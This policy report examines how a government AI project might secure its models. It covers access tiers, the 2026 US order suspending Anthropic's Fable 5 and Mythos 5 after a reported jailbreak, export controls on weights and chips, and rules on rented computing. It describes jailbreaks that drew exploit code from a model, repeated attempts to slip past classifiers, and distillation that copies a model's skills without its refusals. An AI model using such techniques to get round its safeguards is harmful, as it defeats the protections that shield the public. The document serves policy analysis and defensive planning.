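Compartments also keep knowledge from people inside the project who need it to prevent accidents. The physicist Richard Feynman later recounted that staff at the Manhattan Project's uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know that the material becomes much more dangerous in water, and were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. They could plan safe storage only after visitors from Los Alamos noticed the problem and the army allowed Feynman to explain the physics. An AI project could repeat the error if, for instance, the team testing a model for deception did not know that another team had trained it in a way that rewarded concealment.

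At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held open discussions among the scientists although the army preferred to compartmentalize their work strictly. The discussions helped them solve problems across specialities, but also gave Fuchs, a spy, a wide view of the work. A project can't get the full benefit of open discussion without also informing any spy who takes part.

Outside criticism would suffer more, because independent researchers can find errors a developer has missed only if they know what it did. If the project were classified, they could not repeat its experiments or challenge a claim that its model was safe, and project members could not answer them in public. Scher warns that governments could misuse controls on research for political repression or to suppress legitimate work, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research they did not intend to restrict.

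Existing rules offer partial remedies. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, and lets people with authorised access challenge a classification without retribution. It also tells officials to put secret details in a separate addendum where practicable, so the project could publish a finding about a model's dangerous behaviour and withhold the training method. This would work for some safety results but not for those that make no sense without the method. For these, the project would need a group of cleared critics who had access to every compartment and whose careers did not depend on its managers. Each critic would know more than almost anyone else on the staff, which would make them an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

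## Deciding who may use the models

A project that guards its weights and methods still has to decide who may use the finished model. Keeping the model inside the project would limit other people to the benefits of what the project chooses to make for them, while opening it to everyone would give terrorists and rival laboratories part of what the project is trying to protect. American companies and officials tried several arrangements between these extremes in 2026, and one government order led a company to switch off two models for all its customers.

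### Weights, answers and products

An outsider may hold the model's weights, query a model that the project runs, or receive something the project made with the model, such as a software patch or a drug design.

| What the outsider gets | What the outsider can do with it | What the project still controls |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Run, copy and alter the model without limit | Nothing |
| Answers to questions | Use the model for any task that its safeguards allow or fail to stop, and train another model on the answers | Who asks, how often and about what; it can also end the service |
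| A finished product | Use that product, and study it | Which products it makes and when it hands them over |

Tighter limits on access reduce the benefits of the models as well as the risks. A hospital that holds the weights can apply the model to patient records without sending them anywhere. A hospital that queries the model has to trust the operator with its data, but its doctors can still change their questions as the work develops. If it receives only finished products, it depends on the project's staff to understand what it needs. If 20,000 organisations each asked for one product a month and each request took two hours to review, the project would need about 270 full-time reviewers, in addition to the staff who make the products.

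Finished products can also give away a capability. A patch can show an attacker where the flaw is, as in Epoch AI's test with Firefox. The project would therefore have to get patches to users quickly, if possible before publishing the details. A drug design is safer to hand over because it reveals one molecule and very little about the model. Someone would still have to check the design, since a model that can find a medicine can probably find a poison too.

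### From internal use to public service

Under the strictest arrangement, only the project's staff use the model, perhaps behind an air gap. They can distribute products made with it, but they have to guess what outsiders would have used the model for.

A project that wants more people to benefit can admit vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This began Project Glasswing, in which industry partners evaluate the model in defensive work, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Vetting 50 organisations is much easier than vetting millions of people, but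 each organisation then decides which of its employees may use the model, and an intruder can get in with one employee's password.

A developer can also restrict some functions and release the rest. The version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026 refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic had done something similar in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

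The safeguards in such a public service include classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 100 would be dangerous.

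An attacker who can keep trying may eventually get a dangerous request through, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. The same is true of attempts to steal the weights. The developer therefore also has to detect failed attempts and close the attacker's account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, which it admits is a real drawback with customers.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. The company distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, but Anthropic expects people to find some eventually. A government that lets the public use a model has to accept this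 risk or keep the dangerous abilities out of the public version.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a government order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the department had used its national security export controls.

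Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but they had given it only verbal evidence. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. Customers could still use its older models.

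The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it repeated the work with weaker models and many of them found the same vulnerabilities. It also says every model it tested could produce the exploit code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order withheld an ability that customers could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

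On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that, according to MeriTalk, operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because officials could choose its users.

Anthropic made several promises in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three in a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company would look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security,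 and computing power for their tests.

It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, and programmers doing routine work have requests blocked more often than before. The order about one reported jailbreak had also given the government a say in future releases.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

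An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment card details and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. It could ask for passports, but many Americans don't have one. Anthropic says its model was available to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people had to prove their nationality and the check wrongly rejected 1 per cent, 2 million would have to appeal.

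Checks on account holders would still miss many of the people who use the model. Software companies build models into their own products, often through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. If a firm in Ohio uses Fable 5 to answer its customers, Anthropic sees the firm's account, but the person typing may be a Canadian in Toronto. The firm may also run the model as an agent and pass the results to engineers in several countries who never log in. A government that wants to restrict access by nationality has to specify which of these people the restriction covers and give companies enough time to rewrite their contracts and software.

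Even a perfect nationality check would be a poor way to screen users, because nationality is a weak guide to what someone intends. An American fraudster would have kept access to Fable 5. Testers at the UK's AISI who were not American citizens would have lost it, even though AISI had, according to Anthropic, helped test the model's safeguards before launch. Foreign engineers at Anthropic could not use the model while their colleagues repaired its safeguards. Ordinary deemed-export rules exempt permanent residents, but Anthropic mentioned no such exemption in its account of the order.

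Officials may have had good reasons to explain so little. A detailed description of a jailbreak helps people use it, and some evidence comes from sources the government needs to protect. They also had to decide quickly about a model that had been on sale for three days, and they chose a step they could reverse. They could not have recalled published weights. Still, a developer cannot repair a weakness it has to guess at, and officials could have given the details in confidence to a few of its cleared employees.

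Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a "transparent, fair, clear" process for it. It has also proposed that developers score jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they unlock, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily others could discover the method. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure. A government could use these scores to decide when to intervene, provided that government testers did the scoring, because developers benefit from low scores.

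The government also influenced access without issuing an order. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first served only a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that extensive safety tests were needed but objected to "the government picking the customers". A state-led project would have to pick its customers routinely. Firms it turned away would suspect favouritism, and they could be right, since access to the best model might be worth a great deal.

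### The rule on model weights that the government never enforced

The Commerce Department had already written a more detailed control for AI models. On 13 January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most American export controls, announced controls on advanced chips and "certain closed" model weights in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The new category for weights, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model had reached the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

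The category did not cover published weights. It also exempted a closed model built on published weights if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. A further exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than it took to train a model as capable as the best published one. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), regulators would identify the best published model from widely used benchmarks and estimate how many operations it took to train one as good.

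This was a sensible way to control something that a government can only delay. As open models improved, older closed models would drop out of the category, and exporters would no longer need licences for abilities that anyone could download. The weakness was that the control measured ability by training compute. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5's training compute was below the threshold, so the control would not have covered one of the best models of 2025.

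Exporters would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS planned to refuse most applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries. Companies based in those 19 countries could move weights to their own facilities in most other countries if they met security conditions. One condition was that any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less could offer only a few well-defined functions, which the company had to review and secure. Extracting one terabyte of weights in six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second. At 40 kilobytes a second, the internal project in the earlier example would have been just under that threshold, while the public service, at 4 megabytes a second, would have been well over it.

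BIS and the June order treated foreign staff very differently. BIS required no deemed-export licence for the permanent regular employees of companies based in the 19 listed places. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights. This avoided disrupting the laboratories, but it left them to guard against possible spies among their employees.

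The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) points out that this would have reached nearly every closed frontier model, since almost all advanced chips depend on some American technology. The law firm doubted that BIS could enforce this. It was unclear how a developer abroad would learn that it needed an American licence, or why it would apply for one.

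On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The category stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In mid-November 2026 BIS released a rule, mainly about remote access to computing, that removes the category. The new rule was due to take effect when published on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

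### What legal control remains

Without category 4E091, the export regulations have no entry specifically for model weights. They do not cover published weights. Unpublished weights probably still fall under the general rules for unlisted technology, which mainly restrict transfers to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and certain military uses.

The main remaining power is to write to individual companies. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for particular items, customers or destinations, even if the general rules don't require one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule contains a new provision of this kind for computing. The June order seems to have worked similarly, because Lutnick ended it by writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Such an order takes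 effect quickly and need not be public. BIS also relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. These powers suit a government in an emergency, but companies cannot tell in advance what the government will forbid.

It is doubtful whether this power covers people who only query a model. Export law covers goods, software and technology that move to a foreign person, and when somebody in Brazil queries a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The government could argue that some answers, such as detailed instructions for making a listed component, are controlled technology. That argument would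 support a ban on those answers, but hardly a ban on ordinary uses such as helping a Canadian write a job application. Congress considered a bill to extend the law to remote access but had not passed it by mid-November. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it, and the government withdrew it after 18 days.

A state-led project would avoid much of this uncertainty for its own models. A government that owns a model can refuse access to anyone, and one that hires a contractor can list the permitted users in the contract. The government would still need export law to stop permitted users from passing on what they received and to restrain private developers whose models it did not control.

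### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep useful software from foreigners while letting its own citizens use it freely. Until 1996 it regulated strong encryption as a munition. Companies that wanted to export ordinary software usually had to limit its keys to 40 bits, so Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and everybody else a version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, compared with about 3 × 10^38 (2^128) for a 128-bit key. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations.

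US export controls did not keep strong encryption in the country. Copies of Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code as books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. That year, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, before the court decided.

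A closed frontier model is easier to contain than encryption software was. One skilled programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but nobody can write a trillion weights by hand or print them in a book. A developer can also let people use a model without giving them a copy, which few sellers of encryption software could do in the 1990s. The free-speech argument is probably weaker for weights too, because the court in Bernstein's case relied on programmers reading source code and using it to exchange ideas, and people do not read weights that way. The argument would be stronger for research papers, and perhaps for a model's answers.

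The experience with foreign substitutes does apply to AI, because Chinese developers already publish models that are only months behind. A deliberately weak export version can also do harm, as it did with encryption. In 2015, long after the restrictions had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys. Americans were exposed as well as foreigners, because their computers still supported the weak version. A project that gave foreigners a model with poor defensive abilities would run a similar risk. American companies use a great deal of software written abroad, so flaws that foreign programmers missed would be in American systems too.

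### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can query a model can try to copy some of its abilities by distillation. The copier first chooses an ability, such as programming, and prepares many questions that require it. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works. It trains its own model, the student, on the good answers, adjusting the weights so that each word of a good answer becomes more probable. It then tests the student and asks the teacher more questions where the student is still weak. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts.

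Training one model on another's outputs can work very well for a specific skill. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also put the same base model through extensive trial-and-error training without R1's examples, and that version solved 47 per cent. The examples contained full reasoning, which DeepSeek could use because it owned R1. American companies usually hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary.

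Distillation is much less useful for copying a model as a whole. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but more careful tests showed that the small models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and had improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The copier also needs a capable base model to start from and chips to train it. The resulting model may help with things that the original would not, because it does not have to copy the original's refusals.

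In 2026 American developers reported large-scale copying of their models. Anthropic claimed in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had disguised their connections to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. These figures are the companies' own claims, and outsiders cannot check them against the account records. The companies also have commercial and political reasons to attribute Chinese progress to copying. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

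If the answers in the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), the copiers obtained roughly 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. The answers would be too few for the first, long stage of training, but a large supply for the later stage, in which a model learns to reason and complete tasks.

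The text is also small enough to pass through the limits on outbound data that protect the weights. At four bytes a token, it comes to 128 gigabytes, which would take 37 days to send through the internal project's channel of 40 kilobytes a second. A set as small as the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would take about eight hours. The cap delays a theft of the weights by 290 days, but it provides almost no protection against somebody who wants to copy one skill.

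Developers try to detect copiers by looking for groups of accounts that share payment details, working hours or unusually similar questions. A single account may look innocent, since Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer can easily reach. A developer can also verify customers' identities, limit their usage and hide the model's reasoning, although hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to check an answer.

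The government's response has been modest. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised the administration would share information with the companies and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The companies' terms of service already forbid such copying, but they can hardly enforce a contract against a Chinese firm that used false names. A project that served only vetted organisations would have far fewer accounts to watch, and would know whom to question if one requested 100,000 worked examples.

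### What a project gives up by withholding its models

Allowing only internal use would best protect the project's lead. Outsiders could not distil or jailbreak the model, and the project could keep its air gap. But the project would lose the income from customers, who now pay for part of the industry's research. Other businesses would have to do without the best tools or buy them from a competitor abroad.

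Restricting access would also hurt defenders. The June order cut off Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although Anthropic had given them the model to protect software. It did not affect criminals who relied on other models. In July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help defend itself, and more defenders would probably do the same if a government kept its own models from them.

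Officials would naturally begin with vetted defenders they already know, such as banks, cloud providers and power companies. They are less likely to know the volunteer who maintains a small program used in thousands of products, or the town hospital that cannot afford a security team. Adding such people would speed up repairs, but it would also give thieves more accounts to steal. AISI measured a lead over open models in cyber attack of roughly four to seven months. Suppose a small group of large companies repairs 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. It would still have 41 per cent left after four months and 21 per cent after seven. A wider group that repaired 35 per cent a month would have only 18 per cent left after four months, so it would do better even if the extra leaks shortened the lead from seven months to four.

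The project could also adopt a rule for ending the restriction, based on the idea in category 4E091, and release a model once open models can do the same things. For cyber abilities this would add little risk, since attackers would have an equivalent anyway. The rule would work poorly for a model that helps people make biological weapons, because a second source of help would still be dangerous, particularly if it were easier to use. For those abilities, the project would have to keep its safeguards for as long as they made an attack harder, whatever others had published.

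## Controlling chips and remote computing

Chips are easier to control than weights, research methods or answers, because a chip can be in only one data centre at a time and very few companies can make the best ones. Barnett points out that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on a few suppliers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. He thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory would be considerably easier than finding those that buyers already have.

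### Training a model and running one

Chip controls restrict training AI models far more than running them. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who has the finished model needs only enough chips to hold its weights, with some working space. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so 13 H100s can hold the weights, and two standard eight-chip servers can run the model. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the two servers would cost about $1,150 a day.

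Chip controls can therefore keep outsiders from training a frontier model, but they can hardly stop anyone from running a stolen or downloaded one. They can only limit the number of copies. Each copy of this model needs 16 chips, so someone with 16,000 can run a thousand. That limit matters for work that depends on volume, such as searching large amounts of software for flaws or automating a research programme, but much less for a terrorist who needs a few correct answers about a pathogen. To keep such a person from using a released model, a government would have to find and monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may prove prohibitively difficult. Chip controls would be somewhat more effective if a model became dangerous only when it worked on a problem for a very long time, because that would take a large cluster.

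Governments can apply controls at several points between the chip factory and the person who uses the computing power.

| Control | What it can detect or prevent | Who must cooperate | How people get around it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | New factories for advanced chips | Toolmakers and governments, above all in the Netherlands and Japan | Stockpiling, front companies | In force |
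| Chip exports | Direct sales to barred buyers | Chip designers, foundries, customs officers | Foreign subsidiaries, resale | In force, with exceptions |
| Smuggling enforcement | Chips that go missing after a sale | Sellers, distributors, transit countries | Shell companies, false end users | In force, but slow |
| Data-centre reporting | Large clusters and their owners | Operators, host governments | Many small sites, false reports | Partly in force |
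| Limits on rented computing | Large rentals to barred customers | Cloud providers and their suppliers | Intermediaries, several providers | In force since 19 November |
| Checks built into chips | A chip's location, perhaps its use | Chip designers and owners | Tampering, older chips | Voluntary or proposed |

### Chip-making equipment

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. A year later it added tools for certain chips below 16 nanometres, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and to more foreign-made equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, says the purpose is to delay China's development of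 advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

China's output suggests that these controls have had a large effect. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Specialists generally compared its best chip, the Ascend 910C, with Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. The worst shortage is probably in memory, because Chinese factories seem able to make processors in large numbers but lack the HBM to complete them. One forecast for 2026 put China's total new computing power at the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's much faster B300 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. Huawei's domestic production made up about a quarter of that total. Output could rise substantially in 2027 and 2028 if the Chinese memory maker CXMT can produce HBM in volume.

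A Chinese company can also design a chip and have a foreign foundry make it, sometimes through a proxy that hides the real customer. BIS tightened its rules on this in January 2025 and again in November 2026. A foundry now needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel, a friendly country, cannot qualify as authorised, so the rule immediately disrupts their business unless BIS has already approved them.

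Controls on chipmaking equipment work slowly. A factory that cannot buy a machine this year will produce fewer chips in later years, but its customers keep the clusters they already have. A state-led project that expected to need a lead of only a year or two would therefore gain little from new equipment controls.

### Exports of finished chips

American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere since November 2023. By 2026 some exporters were unsure whether the second requirement still applied, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing the broader rule that had absorbed it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the requirement still applied.

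Meanwhile the government had made direct sales to China easier. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert foundry capacity from them. Its shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government also took 25 per cent of the sales revenue, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*.

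*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports an estimate by the think tank CNAS that the 50 per cent cap would permit about 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 performs as many operations a second as an H100 and has more memory, so the permitted quantity is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total that smugglers took to China through 2025. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Nvidia would stop selling H200s to China, but the company announced this after its chief executive, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned and before he returned. A government that wanted to limit China's computing power would have to settle its own licensing policy before it spent much on catching smugglers.

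### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough public estimate of chip smuggling. Epoch found evidence in indictments and investigative journalism that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is enough of any chip to match one H100's peak speed.) Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch gave a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

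Other, weaker evidence also suggests that the trade is large. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that customs records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of Chinese server imports from Malaysia but only $0.6 billion of Malaysian server exports to China. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 85,000 chips. Some of the difference may come from how the two countries classify goods in transit.

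Enforcement can move slowly even against a firm that officials already suspect. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia, over possible diversion of chips to China. Officials later inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it by June 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence for American exports, until 23 November 2026. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China, and Nvidia had just reinstated him. China calls the suspicion groundless, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

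The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department listed six other companies with Megaspeed, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied diverting chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them come from Taiwan and the listing lacked a designation that extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, which would limit the gap to weaker chips.

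Better enforcement would lengthen a lead by months at most. If Epoch's median estimate is right, China would have had two-thirds as much computing power without any smuggling. Under the formula for catching up by independent development, that reduction would add four to five months to the lead if the compute a follower needs falls threefold a year, and about two months if it falls tenfold. This effect would also take time, because chips already in China will keep working for years.

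### Counting chips in data centres

A government that knows where large clusters are can notice when one changes hands or when chips disappear. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes, and these use a lot of electricity. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 H100s. A cluster of 750 needs about one megawatt and would not stand out among commercial buildings.

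Reporting requirements remain patchy. Since November 2026, suppliers have had to send BIS monthly reports on chips shipped without a licence to American-owned companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion. The reports name the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review (2026). Malaysia's trade minister announced the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Neither measure would show who was using the chips on a given day.

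### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

For several years a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for rent, a figure that covers customers of every nationality. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without checks on customers, the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power. In May 2025 BIS only warned suppliers that training AI for Chinese companies in rented data centres was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses.

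The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds a licence requirement for suppliers that send advanced chips, the servers that contain them, or related software and technology to foreign data centres. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of the more than 20 other places under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

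The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Sites are linked if a physical or digital connection lets them work as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The law firms' summaries differ on whether the 12 million units apply to each restricted company or to all of them together, which matters for a data centre with several medium-sized Chinese customers.

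BIS expects suppliers to check their customers' customers by obtaining the data centre's own screening records, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls its customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers a customer in Singapore, for example, that trains a model for a Chinese company or provides one to it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to ask customers what they intend to train and to reserve the right to audit them and cut them off.

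A licence can become necessary long after the chips are sold. If a data centre that has served only European customers starts renting a large cluster to a Chinese company, BIS treats the rental as a new transfer of the chips already installed there. Operators that had such customers before the rule have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, but the supplier has to report these arrangements. BIS will have to find out whether exempted clusters are also being used to train other models.

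Suppliers now also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies. BIS also announced that it interprets its 2023 controls broadly, as already requiring a licence if a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since many companies had understood such rentals to be legal.

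The new rule has two weaknesses. It does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have never been exported, so the rule's terms would still allow a Chinese company to rent computing power from an American site. Its legal authority is also uncertain. BIS had urged Congress to pass the pending bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, as WilmerHale observes, but only the House had passed the bill. A data-centre operator that lost a large contract because of the rule would have reason to sue, although export-control decisions are hard to challenge in court.

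### How much training the threshold permits

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 15,832. The threshold of 12 million equals about 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s.

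Suppose that a company rents exactly this much, uses it for one training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and achieves 40 per cent of the peak speed. The total is:

758 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 190 times as much. At the assumed rate, the company would need 53 years to match it. Different assumptions change these figures considerably. Chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and some developers now do much of their training in that format. A company could also run for longer or rent from several providers.

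| Rental just below the threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
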